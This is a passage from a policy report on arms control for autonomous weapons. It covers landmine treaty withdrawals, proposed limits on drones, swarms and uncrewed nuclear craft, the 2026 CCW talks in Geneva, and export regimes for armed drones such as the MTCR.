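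Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that Finland plans to buy a million Finnish-made mines for €100 million. They would roughly replace the stock Finland destroyed after joining the mine ban treaty in 2012. Poland also plans to produce mines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that the two countries' plans involve millions of mines.

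These withdrawals fit the theory of self-enforcing agreements. Russia had never joined, so the treaty restricted its neighbours but not the army they feared. Joining carried little risk for them while an invasion seemed unlikely. Finland and Poland became parties only in 2012, long after most of Europe, which suggests they had doubts from the start.

Danger alone does not explain who left, though. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, although its border is much shorter than Finland's. Lebanon joined soon after a war with Israel. It has suffered badly from mines and may see them mainly as a danger to its own people.

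The treaty's exit clause probably affected the timing. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it stays bound until the war ends. The clause is meant to prevent parties from dropping the ban when they are most tempted to use mines. But it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave before it knows whether war will come. Ukraine could not leave in time, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty while the war lasts. Global Rift reports that legal experts, the UN and Canada object that parties have no right to suspend it.

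The five governments at least left openly, which gave everyone months of warning, whereas the Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated. Destroying their old stocks also slowed the five governments' return to mines. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026), Finland expects to have its full mine capability only by the end of 2027, almost two years after it left. A state that left a treaty on autonomous weapons might need only an afternoon to update the software on drones it already had, so such a treaty would be far easier to abandon unless it also removed hardware.

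The treaty still binds the countries that remain in it. According to the same article, Sweden's defence research agency has warned that, under Sweden's interpretation of the ban, Swedish troops cannot plan or operate alongside Finnish mines. This puts some pressure on Finland, because its mines will make it harder for an ally to help. It also puts pressure on Sweden to relax its interpretation or leave the treaty.

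### Why some limits held

In the 2022 CNAS study, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth explain this kind of record by how desirable and how feasible a limit is. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value compared with how horrible it seems, whether because of the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians or the risk to stability. Feasibility depends on whether the line is clear, whether armies can comply, whether others can verify that they do, and how many states have to agree. A limit is most likely to succeed when both are high.

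| Limit | Military value to the states it restrains | Clear line? | Could forces comply? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sea mines, 1907 | High | Partly: a fixed time limit, but a loophole on purpose | Only with reliable mechanisms | Failed in the First World War |
| Submarines, 1936 | Very high | Yes | Hardly | Collapsed |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Fairly low | Yes | Yes | Mostly held, with one vast breach |
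| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Scattered mines, 1996 | Moderate, and states can keep the weapon | Yes, in numbers | Yes, at a cost | Hard to know |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate, but high next to Russia | Yes | Yes | Mostly held until five states left |

Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually last longer than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, because militaries in wartime tend to stretch the permitted uses. The submarine rules are the clearest example. They also find that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. Complicated limits have sometimes worked, as in the American-Soviet missile treaties, but those treaties involved only two states and applied in peacetime.

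The framework is better at explaining past cases than predicting new ones. It gives no measure of how much clarity can make up for high military value, and someone who knows that a treaty failed can easily conclude that the weapon was too useful. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth listed the landmine ban among the largely successful ones. They warned that time can change both desirability and feasibility, which fits the ban's later weakening but would also have fitted its strengthening. The framework is still useful for comparing proposals because it shows which problem each would have to overcome.

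### Small anti-personnel drones

*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a 2020 post setting out the Future of Life Institute's view, argues that small drones built to hunt people should be among the first weapons to ban. It estimates that mass production could cut their price to $100 each. If half of them fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400, and an attacker could kill 100,000 people for $40 million with drones that fit in a shipping container. The post also warns that attackers could choose victims by face, clothing or ethnicity. These are guesses about future technology and leave out the victims' defences, but they explain why the post considers such drones weapons of mass destruction.

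According to the post, major powers would lose little by giving them up. That is harder to believe now that armies in Ukraine depend on small armed drones, including the piloted ones that CNAS's broader ban would also prohibit. A ban would also be hard to put into practice because companies and hobbyists make similar drones, so nearly every country would have to join.

One reader of the post also pointed out that requiring a human in the loop might achieve nothing if someone in an office just presses "confirm" every time. Another thought that organised crime would eventually get the weapons, because delivery companies and universities were developing the same navigation software. The author replied that amateurs cannot build such drones on the scale of a major military, and that defences might keep up with small programmes. This is a reasonable argument for an imperfect ban, and resembles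 Trager's about biological weapons.

A ban modelled on the laser protocol would require armies to give up less. States could prohibit drones designed to select people by face or ethnicity while keeping those that attack vehicles or have a pilot. The prohibited drones would horrify people, and armies would lose little without them, though an army might still want face recognition to kill enemy commanders. Investigators who recovered a drone might also find a list of faces in its memory, which would be much clearer evidence of a violation than ordinary recognition software.

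### Swarms

A swarm is a large group of drones that coordinate with each other. Trager worries about swarms because they free an attacker from needing an operator for each weapon, so violence could reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. Rival swarms would also have to be unpredictable to avoid defeat, which could make them unpredictable even to their designers.

An agreement on drone swarms would need fewer states than one on single drones, because Trager expects that only larger actors could build the hardware for sophisticated swarms. The software is easier to copy. But swarms may be very useful, and Trager thinks some powerful states will likely refuse to give them up. Swarms could also be so decisive that even good monitoring may not be enough.

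Swarms are also hard to define precisely. If a treaty defined a swarm as 100 or more coordinated drones, an army could launch two groups of 99 and connect them after take-off. The American-Soviet missile treaties avoided some such problems by limiting launchers, which satellites could count. The United States and China could similarly limit the large containers or aircraft that release drones in bulk. But this would work only for swarms that need special launchers, and ordinary lorries can carry small drones.

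### Uncrewed nuclear delivery systems

Horowitz and Scharre suggested in 2021 that nuclear powers agree not to use uncrewed bombers, submarines and similar craft that could carry a nuclear weapon for hours or days. Such a craft could be hacked, get lost or malfunction with a warhead aboard. The ban would have to exclude ballistic missiles, which have never had crews. The Lima statement does not rule out such craft, since a president could decide to launch one and then lose control of it.

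This limit looks the most feasible of the three. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The craft would be large enough for satellites or inspectors to find some of them, although a bomber that can fly with or without a crew would be hard to classify. Most nuclear powers also have good reasons not to put a warhead on a craft they might lose. CNAS notes that bans on weapons in new places, such as Antarctica and the Moon, worked only where it was clear what was banned and the weapons had little military value. Both conditions could apply here.

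Russia is the main obstacle to a ban. It has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean and avoid American missile defences. Russia would be unlikely to give it up without something in return, perhaps limits on those defences. The other nuclear powers could agree on a ban without Russia and would lose little by doing so, but the ban would not cover the state most likely to deploy the weapon.

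## The Geneva talks and the choice of forum

The other nuclear powers could ban uncrewed nuclear bombers more easily without Russia, and governments face a similar choice over autonomous weapons. They can write a rule that Russia and the United States will accept, or a stricter one without them. So far they have tried the first approach, through the CCW in Geneva. In November 2026 its parties agreed to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years, but put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

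### What the consensus rule does

In the CCW, consensus means that no party formally objects. A government can join a consensus on a text it dislikes, as Turkey did in September. But one party's objection can block a new protocol, a mandate to negotiate one or even a meeting's agenda.

A protocol binds only the states that separately accept it. Russia could therefore stay out and let the others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons. It still has reasons to object. Other governments would judge Russian weapons by the new standard, and a rule that most states follow can eventually become customary law, which can bind even states that never signed the treaty.

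Under the consensus rule, treaty supporters can block a text they find too weak, just as opponents can block one they find too strong, but deadlock hurts the supporters more. If the parties agree on nothing, a government that wants no new rules gets what it wanted, while one that wants a treaty may also lose the talks. In a war of attrition like the one Fearon describes, the side that loses less from delay can usually hold out longer.

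The rule also makes earlier compromises easy to undo. The GGE on LAWS drafted its text on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could accept a paragraph for two years and reject it on the last night.

The CCW's newest protocol, on unexploded shells and bombs, dates from 2003. In 2006 the parties failed to agree on a protocol for mines other than anti-personnel mines, after what Austria's delegate called "five years of intensive work" in the United Nations record of the meeting. They also failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on cluster munitions. Norway then started talks outside the CCW that led to a cluster munitions treaty, but no similar treaty followed for the other mines, so a failure in Geneva does not always lead to a treaty elsewhere.

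### From guiding principles to a draft

The experts' 11 guiding principles of 2019 affirmed that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people stay responsible for using them, but prohibited nothing. In 2021 the CCW's Review Conference, where the parties set its direction every five years, agreed only to more talks. In 2023 the parties asked the expert group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed text, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted voluntary guidelines could work on the same draft.

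The group met for ten days a year. The number of states asking to start negotiations grew slowly. Forty-two states asked in September 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. A year later 47 did, and the African parties made a similar appeal in a separate statement.

Many of these governments favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but they disagree about what to prohibit. The narrowest proposal would prohibit only weapons that no army could use lawfully, such as a drone whose crew cannot foresee or limit what it will attack. Existing law forbids such a drone, so the prohibition would only make the law clearer. The ICRC would also prohibit every autonomous weapon that targets people. A gun that fires at anyone who enters a fenced border strip would then be illegal, whereas under the narrowest proposal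 an army could still use it within certain limits. Both proposals would allow an army to use a drone that attacks only radars, within set limits.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the main provisions are:

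- a working characterisation of autonomous weapons
- a statement that international humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions
- a requirement for control and human judgement, with some measures for achieving it
- steps to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, including the risk of bias
- a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

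The characterisation has an important exception. On the day of adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said the exception depends partly on whether the people planning an attack have chosen a "specific group of targets". A missile that can only search for six tanks an officer has already identified would apparently fall outside the characterisation, while a drone that attacks any tank it finds in a valley would fall inside it, because the system selects which tanks to attack. It is less clear how the exception applies to a drone that can do both, since the test is what a system can do, not how an army uses it.

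Several delegations complained about what the group had removed. Ireland said the chair's draft of 5 June had still included the need for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable, and for states to repeat their legal reviews after modifying a weapon. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets, and the ICRC regretted the loss of a prohibition on unpredictable weapons, which it said had broad support. Austria said, without naming them, that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

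The remaining text is close to the narrow version of the two-tier approach. France and Spain told the preparatory meeting that the report includes both tiers, while Cuba complained that it does not reflect the approach. Sari's analysis of the characterisation, published on EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which also describes this disagreement well.

### Votes and proposals before the conference

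On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. The Assembly can only make recommendations, so the vote put pressure on the CCW but did not oblige it to act.

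The number of supporters has barely changed since the committee's first vote on the subject in 2023, when 164 states were in favour. But the request has become stronger since the 2025 resolution, which asked the CCW only to finish the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiation". The opposition has also become stronger, because the United States voted for the first two resolutions but against the next two.

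The vote does not show that 163 states want a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count Stop Killer Robots made halfway through the Review Conference, is a better measure of support for a treaty. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

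Governments went to the conference with very different ideas about what the experts should do next:

| Who | Proposed task | Proposed time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days, with a draft in 2027 |
| Peru | Negotiate a protocol | 30 days, with a draft by 2028 |
| United States | Work out how existing law applies and write a non-binding text | Five years |
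| Russia | Continue discussions | No deadline |

Peru's proposal had special weight because its ambassador, Elmer Schialer, was to chair the committee dealing with autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports the American timetable. In September the American delegation had also suggested more meetings each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law.

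European states took different positions. Belgium, France and Germany wrote a paper with Singapore for the September meeting, setting out options that included extending the existing mandate. Belgium also joined the group of seven. France said the new mandate could be for negotiations but offered to work towards whatever could win consensus, and Britain asked only for a way forward with broad support. Ireland and Norway wanted negotiations to start at once.

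### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Peru's idea of a binding protocol by 2028 still won the backing of a clear majority early in the week, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then changed:

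| Time | Task in the draft mandate |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" both in brackets, with weaker alternatives beside them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
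| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By about two in the morning, the draft no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Supporters of a treaty gave up both terms.

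Løvold favours a treaty. Much of this account concerns closed meetings, so the details of who objected to what are second-hand. Jurist confirms the main result, which is that the experts have a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Both accounts attribute the lack of a treaty mandate to Russia and the United States. But Løvold mentions only Russian objections in the last hours, so it is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text.

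*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement". The new mandate goes further than the last one because the experts now have to write an instrument instead of a set of elements. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter little in practice, since diplomats will have to agree on every sentence either way. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the mandate no longer commits the experts to prohibiting anything.

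Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". None of the 98 states blocked the weaker mandate. They probably feared that the talks would otherwise end, because the experts' previous mandate had already run out.

### The arguments over a binding treaty

The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports a joint appeal in August, in which ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric asked for a binding instrument. The ICRC's main legal argument is that people who build and use weapons can't tell from general principles what to do. Its delegate told the September meeting that the experts' report mostly repeats such principles where it should give specific guidance. Stop Killer Robots adds that armies are already using these technologies, so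 every year of delay puts civilians at risk.

The United States replied in September that the experts needed more time, for example to work out when a state should review a modified weapon. Singapore warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. The ICRC answers that negotiators can settle the open questions while they write the treaty. Norway pointed out that the CCW's talks on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s had combined negotiations with meetings of technical experts. This argument answers the American point about time better than it answers Singapore's, because further study will not bring in a government that wants to keep the weapon.

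Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient, and Russia would let each state decide the form of human control. Austria fears that this would produce a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and weaken the law. The American position lends some support to Austria's concern, because the United States asked for more work on how existing rules apply. If the rules need that much explaining, the dispute is mainly over whether each army should interpret them for itself or all armies should accept the same interpretation.

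India worried that new rules could hold back legitimate research. A two-tier treaty need not do this, because it would restrict particular weapons and uses, not civilian software. However, a ban on targeting people could discourage companies from selling armies software that recognises people, even for rescue work.

Some legal scholars doubt that a treaty could define clearly enough which weapons it covers. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that weapons become autonomous in small steps, so states would struggle to agree where a ban begins and would be tempted to cheat. They recommended that governments develop standards gradually through their own policies and shared practice. The characterisation of September 2026 partly addresses this objection, because it gives 128 states, including the main military powers, common words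 for the weapons they are discussing. Sceptics can reply that the wording is provisional and that Sari's example of networked components shows how broadly it might be read. A treaty could avoid part of this problem by basing some rules on the target, because investigators can usually tell whether a weapon attacked a person or a radar, even if they cannot measure how autonomous it was.

### Treaties outside the CCW

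After the conference, Løvold concluded that states that want rules on AI weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". Governments have used several ways around a consensus rule before:

| Route | Example | Major powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willing states negotiate on their own | Bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) | The United States, Russia and China stayed out |
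| The General Assembly votes on a text that consensus talks failed to adopt | Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | China joined later, the United States signed but never ratified, and Russia stayed out |
| The General Assembly calls negotiations that can end in a vote | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | No nuclear-armed state joined |

Majority voting can be quick. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, but the UN General Assembly adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The ban on cluster munitions took about fifteen months from the first meeting in Oslo to an agreed text. The talks on autonomous weapons had lasted more than twelve years by November 2026.

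Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. A single state could then no longer block the start of negotiations, but it could probably still block the result. Under the article, states must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the Convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

A treaty without the main military powers could contain much stricter rules, but the rules would apply to fewer of the relevant weapons. Suppose a weak text would prevent 10 percent of unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons worldwide, and a strict treaty would prevent 80 percent of those by its members. The strict treaty would prevent more attacks only if its members would otherwise carry out more than an eighth of the total. If they would carry out 5 percent, it would prevent 4 percent.

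This comparison leaves out any effect on countries that do not join. In the same example, the strict treaty would match the weak text if it also led outsiders to commit about 6 percent fewer unlawful attacks, perhaps because allies refused to operate alongside their drones. Supporters of the mine ban claim that it influenced outsiders in this way, although its record with them is mixed. The weak text could also prevent nothing, if each government interpreted it to allow whatever its army was already doing.

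The history of cluster munitions gives evidence for both sides. The United States opposed negotiations in the CCW in 2006 but accepted them in June 2007, a few months after the Norwegian talks began. The competing talks seem to have made it more flexible. By 2011 the United States and other large producers were backing a draft CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states, most of which had signed the stricter ban from the Norwegian talks, rejected the draft because they thought it would make newer munitions look legitimate. Their refusal protected the stricter standard but left the largest owners of these weapons under no new limits.

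It is uncertain how many states would join a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. South Africa wanted the CCW to start negotiations but warned that moving them elsewhere could deepen divisions. South Korea also wanted to keep all the major states involved. Some of the 98 states on the campaigners' list may therefore support a binding protocol only inside the CCW. Russia calls talks in other forums counterproductive. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) said that the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons pursued an "unacceptable goal". Russia could stay out of a separate treaty, but its objections suggest that it thinks one could still do harm.

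### What states gain and risk by deferring the legal form

The parties to the CCW have started negotiations before without specifying whether the result would be binding. In December 2002 they told their experts to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war. Within a year they had adopted Protocol V, which combines a binding duty to clear unexploded munitions with a voluntary annex on good practice. Switzerland and Norway said in September 2026 that they could accept a similar mixture for autonomous weapons, though both still wanted binding rules. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because an army gives up much less by clearing munitions after a war than by limiting a weapon it wants to use.

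Deferring the decision on whether the text will be binding keeps the United States and Russia in the talks while the experts write it. A government that would refuse to discuss a treaty may still explain how it tests its drones or when it lets them attack without approval. Governments may also find a binding rule easier to accept once they know exactly what it would require.

But it is hard to draft rules without knowing whether they will be law. Turkey accepted the word "must" in the September report only on the understanding that it describes obligations each state already has. Governments that fear the text may become binding have reason to weaken every sentence, and governments that want a treaty may accept those changes to keep the talks going. The weakened text may then become the protocol.

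Opponents also get two chances to veto, first over the instrument's contents and then over whether it is binding. A government could help write strict rules and insist at the end that they remain voluntary. Meanwhile, its army may buy thousands of drones that the rules would restrict, which would make a binding limit harder to accept in 2028 than in 2026. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason not to start talks elsewhere. Most of the officials Blanchard and Goussac interviewed wanted to exhaust the options inside the UN first, and the CCW will remain one of those options for another two years.

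Supporters of a treaty can reduce this risk by preparing an alternative while the experts work. If one or two states block a finished draft in 2028, the others could take it to the General Assembly for a vote, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty, or open it for signature themselves. Either route would save the time needed to write a new text. But a draft weakened to satisfy Russia would be a poor basis for a treaty that Russia did not join, so they would first have to decide which deleted provisions to restore.

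## Agreements among suppliers to limit the spread

Russia and the United States oppose a treaty that would restrict their own autonomous weapons, but they might accept one that kept such weapons from other states. In 2022 the political scientist Robert Trager proposed such an arrangement, based on the rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments have tried weaker versions for drones, through a group of missile suppliers founded in 1987 and a declaration on armed drones in 2016. More than fifty states have still acquired large armed drones.

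### Trager's proposal

Trager accepts that nobody may be able to keep simple AI out of small drones. The proposal concerns sophisticated weapons that few can build, especially swarms. It would work as follows:

1. A small number of powers may develop, and perhaps stockpile, advanced autonomous weapons.
2. These holders agree not to share the technology.
3. Other states promise not to develop or deploy it.
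4. States that would otherwise be at a disadvantage receive security guarantees in return.
5. The holders look for violations and punish them, because each new owner would reduce their advantage.

In another version, states would ban the simpler weapons that many of them could build, and the few states able to build more advanced ones would keep their special status by enforcing the ban. Trager also wants technical standards that make it harder to turn commercial AI into a weapon. The precedent is an electronic lock that prevents unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States developed the lock and then shared it with the Soviet Union.

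Trager thinks a non-proliferation scheme is more feasible than a ban because "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". Some major powers seem unwilling to give up autonomous weapons. A ban would also require them to accept intrusive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. Under the non-proliferation scheme, monitors would look for transfers, and for programmes in states that had promised not to have any. Nobody would have to prove that American or Chinese drones cannot attack on their own.

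The nuclear record is the best evidence for the scheme. In the early 1960s President Kennedy expected the number of nuclear-armed states to grow rapidly, but there are only nine today. Trager gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and related measures, but notes that some scholars think the treaty's promise of civilian nuclear technology helped states move closer to building a bomb. Autonomous weapons, however, have no ingredient comparable to the enriched uranium or plutonium in nuclear weapons, which is hard to make and fairly hard to hide. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* proposes a similar regime for AI, combined with norms on its use, but warns that the regime may be less effective for AI than it has been for nuclear weapons.

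### When suppliers have reason to hold back

Restraint among suppliers is another repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose three states can build an advanced swarm, and each can sell one every year. A sale adds 4 to the seller's payoff, but it also creates a new danger that subtracts 2 from the payoff of each of the three suppliers, including the seller.

| What happens in a year | Payoff to one supplier |
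| --- | --- |
| Nobody sells | 0 |
| It alone sells | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| All three sell | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| The other two sell and it does not | −4 |

All three suppliers do better if nobody sells, but each is tempted to sell. By the formula for self-enforcing agreements, at a discount factor of 0.9, the others need to catch only about one secret sale in nine for the agreement to hold. That should be easy for large drones, which buyers often display in military parades, and harder for software.

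The agreement fails if one supplier worries less about the buyers than the others do. If each sale harms that supplier by only 1, it gets 4 − 3 = 1 when everyone sells, which is better than the 0 it gets from restraint. The agreement also fails if an outsider can supply the same customers, because a member that turns down a sale then loses 4 and the customer buys from the outsider instead. Both problems appeared in the drone trade.

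### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Seven states founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles and uncrewed aircraft that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its 35 current members follow common guidelines voluntarily, and each government decides on its own exports.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres under Category I. Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these drones and approve them only on rare occasions, and they may not export factories for making them. Category II includes other drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whose export members have more freedom to approve. The payloads in the table are approximate.

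| Drone | Payload | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MQ-9 Reaper (United States) | 1,700 kg | I |
| Akinci (Turkey) | 1,500 kg | I |
| Bayraktar TB2 (Turkey) | 150 kg | II |
| Shahed-136 attack drone (Iran) | 50 kg | II |
| Small battlefield quadcopter | A few kg, over a short range | Neither |

These thresholds made sense for keeping nuclear warheads off missiles, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous a drone is in a conventional war. A TB2 carries far less than the threshold payload and can still destroy a tank or a crowded market stall. The thresholds also take no account of autonomy, so a quadcopter that finds and attacks people by itself falls outside both categories.

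Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) said in their *Message on the Occasion of the 35th Anniversary* that it had significantly reduced access to the technology for delivering weapons of mass destruction. The Congressional Research Service says the regime's standards are widely regarded as effective. For armed drones, the regime mainly limited American sales. The United States exported Category I drones to only a few close allies, such as Britain, France and Italy, while other countries turned to other suppliers.

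### Who supplied the armed drones

DroneXL (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought armed drones from China in the 2010s because the United States would not sell them any. China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, although it agreed in 1992 to follow its guidelines. China delivered 163 strike-capable drones between 2008 and 2018, according to *Drone Transfers Data*, a summary of SIPRI figures by the American think tank CSIS. *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), by the British monitoring group Drone Wars, found that nine of the eleven states that first acquired armed drones between 2013 and 2018 got them from China. Over the next three years, another eleven states acquired them, six from Turkey and three from China.

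Turkey has since become the dominant supplier. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) reports that 24 states with no armed drones have bought their first from Turkey since the start of 2021, as have eight that already had armed drones from elsewhere. The group's November list has 54 states with large, reusable armed drones. Some entries are doubtful. Jordan may have withdrawn its drones from service, for example, and those in Somalia may belong to Turkish forces. The list leaves out one-way attack drones, which explode on their targets, so it understates how far armed drones have spread.

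CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. Small Wars Journal (2026) counts 1,959 drones of all kinds in Africa, more than half of them bought since 2020. The United States has supplied only 29 drones there since that year.

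The ranking of suppliers is different for the two largest customers at war. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports SIPRI data showing that the United States and Iran account for 86 percent of military drone exports. Iran has also armed Hezbollah and the Houthis, according to CNAS, so a supplier agreement without Iran would do little to keep drones from armed groups.

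Members as well as outsiders weaken the MTCR. Turkey, a member, has delivered the Akinci, which exceeds the Category I threshold three times over, to countries including Azerbaijan, Mali and Morocco. The Akinci's manufacturer has also agreed to produce it jointly in Saudi Arabia, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against exporting factories. The other members have no agreed penalty for such transfers.

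American refusals to sell drones may have helped to create Turkey's drone industry. Sainz (2026), in *Turkey's Drone Industry*, attributes the industry's rise to state support for domestic production after earlier sanctions. But the refusals did set buyers back somewhat, because the first substitutes were often poor. A US military report in 2019 suggested that crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one working drone of the several it had bought from China. Denying a technology can therefore delay other countries for some years, but it may also give them a reason to build their own.

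### How the United States loosened its own restraint

The United States helped to found the MTCR and has since reinterpreted its guidelines several times. Beginning in 2017, it asked the other members to relax the rules for some drones. It then acted alone:

| Date | American policy |
| --- | --- |
| July 2020 | Treat selected Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h as Category II |
| January 2025 | Review some Category I exports more flexibly for partners with strong export controls |
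| September 2025 | Review drone exports in the same way as exports of crewed fighter aircraft |

The last change treats drones like crewed aircraft, which the regime doesn't cover, so the presumption of denial no longer applies to them. Reuters (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports a US official saying the aim was to become "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. In August 2026, *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (CPM Defence Network, 2026) reported that the US government still wanted to strengthen drone exports.

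CNAS blames American adherence to the MTCR for the rise of Chinese and Turkish competitors. Adherence probably explains only part of that rise, since by CNAS's own data the United States rarely sold armed drones even after the 2020 change. The first Trump administration approved Reapers for the Emirates in 2020, for example, but the Biden administration paused the sale for reasons unrelated to payload or range. Turkish drones are also cheaper and arrive sooner.

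A stronger argument for selling is that a buyer the United States refuses may get the same weapon from China with fewer restrictions. Buyers of American weapons must accept limits on use and resale, and American officials check whether they comply, while China attaches no human rights conditions. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further and calls the targeted spread of American missiles and drones "part of the solution". But other suppliers may copy the exception. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it seem legitimate to relax them for missiles later.

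This history casts doubt on Trager's fifth step, in which the states that hold a weapon limit its spread to protect their advantage. The United States, China and Turkey have each seen exports as a way to gain influence. They might behave differently with a weapon that could threaten their own forces. A drone swarm able to sink an aircraft carrier would worry Washington in a way that Togo's Turkish TB2 drones do not.

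### The 2016 declaration on armed drones

In October 2016 the Obama administration tried to set standards for the trade in armed drones. The text, in CNAS's *Joint Declaration for the Export and Subsequent Use of Armed or Strike-Enabled* (2016), affirms that international law applies to these drones and that exports should follow existing arms control norms. Exporters should consider whether a buyer has kept its international obligations, voluntarily report their exports "where appropriate", and continue discussions. The declaration adds that none of this should undermine a state's legitimate interest in making, exporting or acquiring the drones.

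Forty-five states, including the United States, initially backed the agreement on armed drones, and the total later reached 53. Important absentees included China, Israel, France and the United Arab Emirates, as Jensen (2016) noted in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*. Turkey was also missing from the original list. Israel suspected the wording was meant to hurt its drone industry, according to Defense News' *Uncertainty at State Department holding up new agreement on armed drones*. Human rights groups thought the agreement was too loose.

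The signatories planned to meet in early 2017 to discuss more detailed standards, but the new American administration put the meeting on hold. Work resumed later that year in a smaller group. By then the declaration had attracted little attention at the United Nations. *Mapping UN and state activity on armed drones* (2018), a review by the campaign group Article 36, found that only Ireland and the Netherlands had mentioned it in statements there.

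Nigeria's case shows how little the declaration required. The country signed in 2016, when it already had Chinese armed drones, and later bought Turkish ones. In December 2023, a Nigerian drone strike killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival. The president ordered an investigation. The declaration did not specify what suppliers should do after such a strike, and neither of the two main suppliers, China and Turkey, had signed it.

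SIPRI's review of 2025, *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, finds that there is still no binding agreement dedicated to armed drones. It adds that attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles, which makes it harder to decide which rules should apply.

### Controls on AI chips

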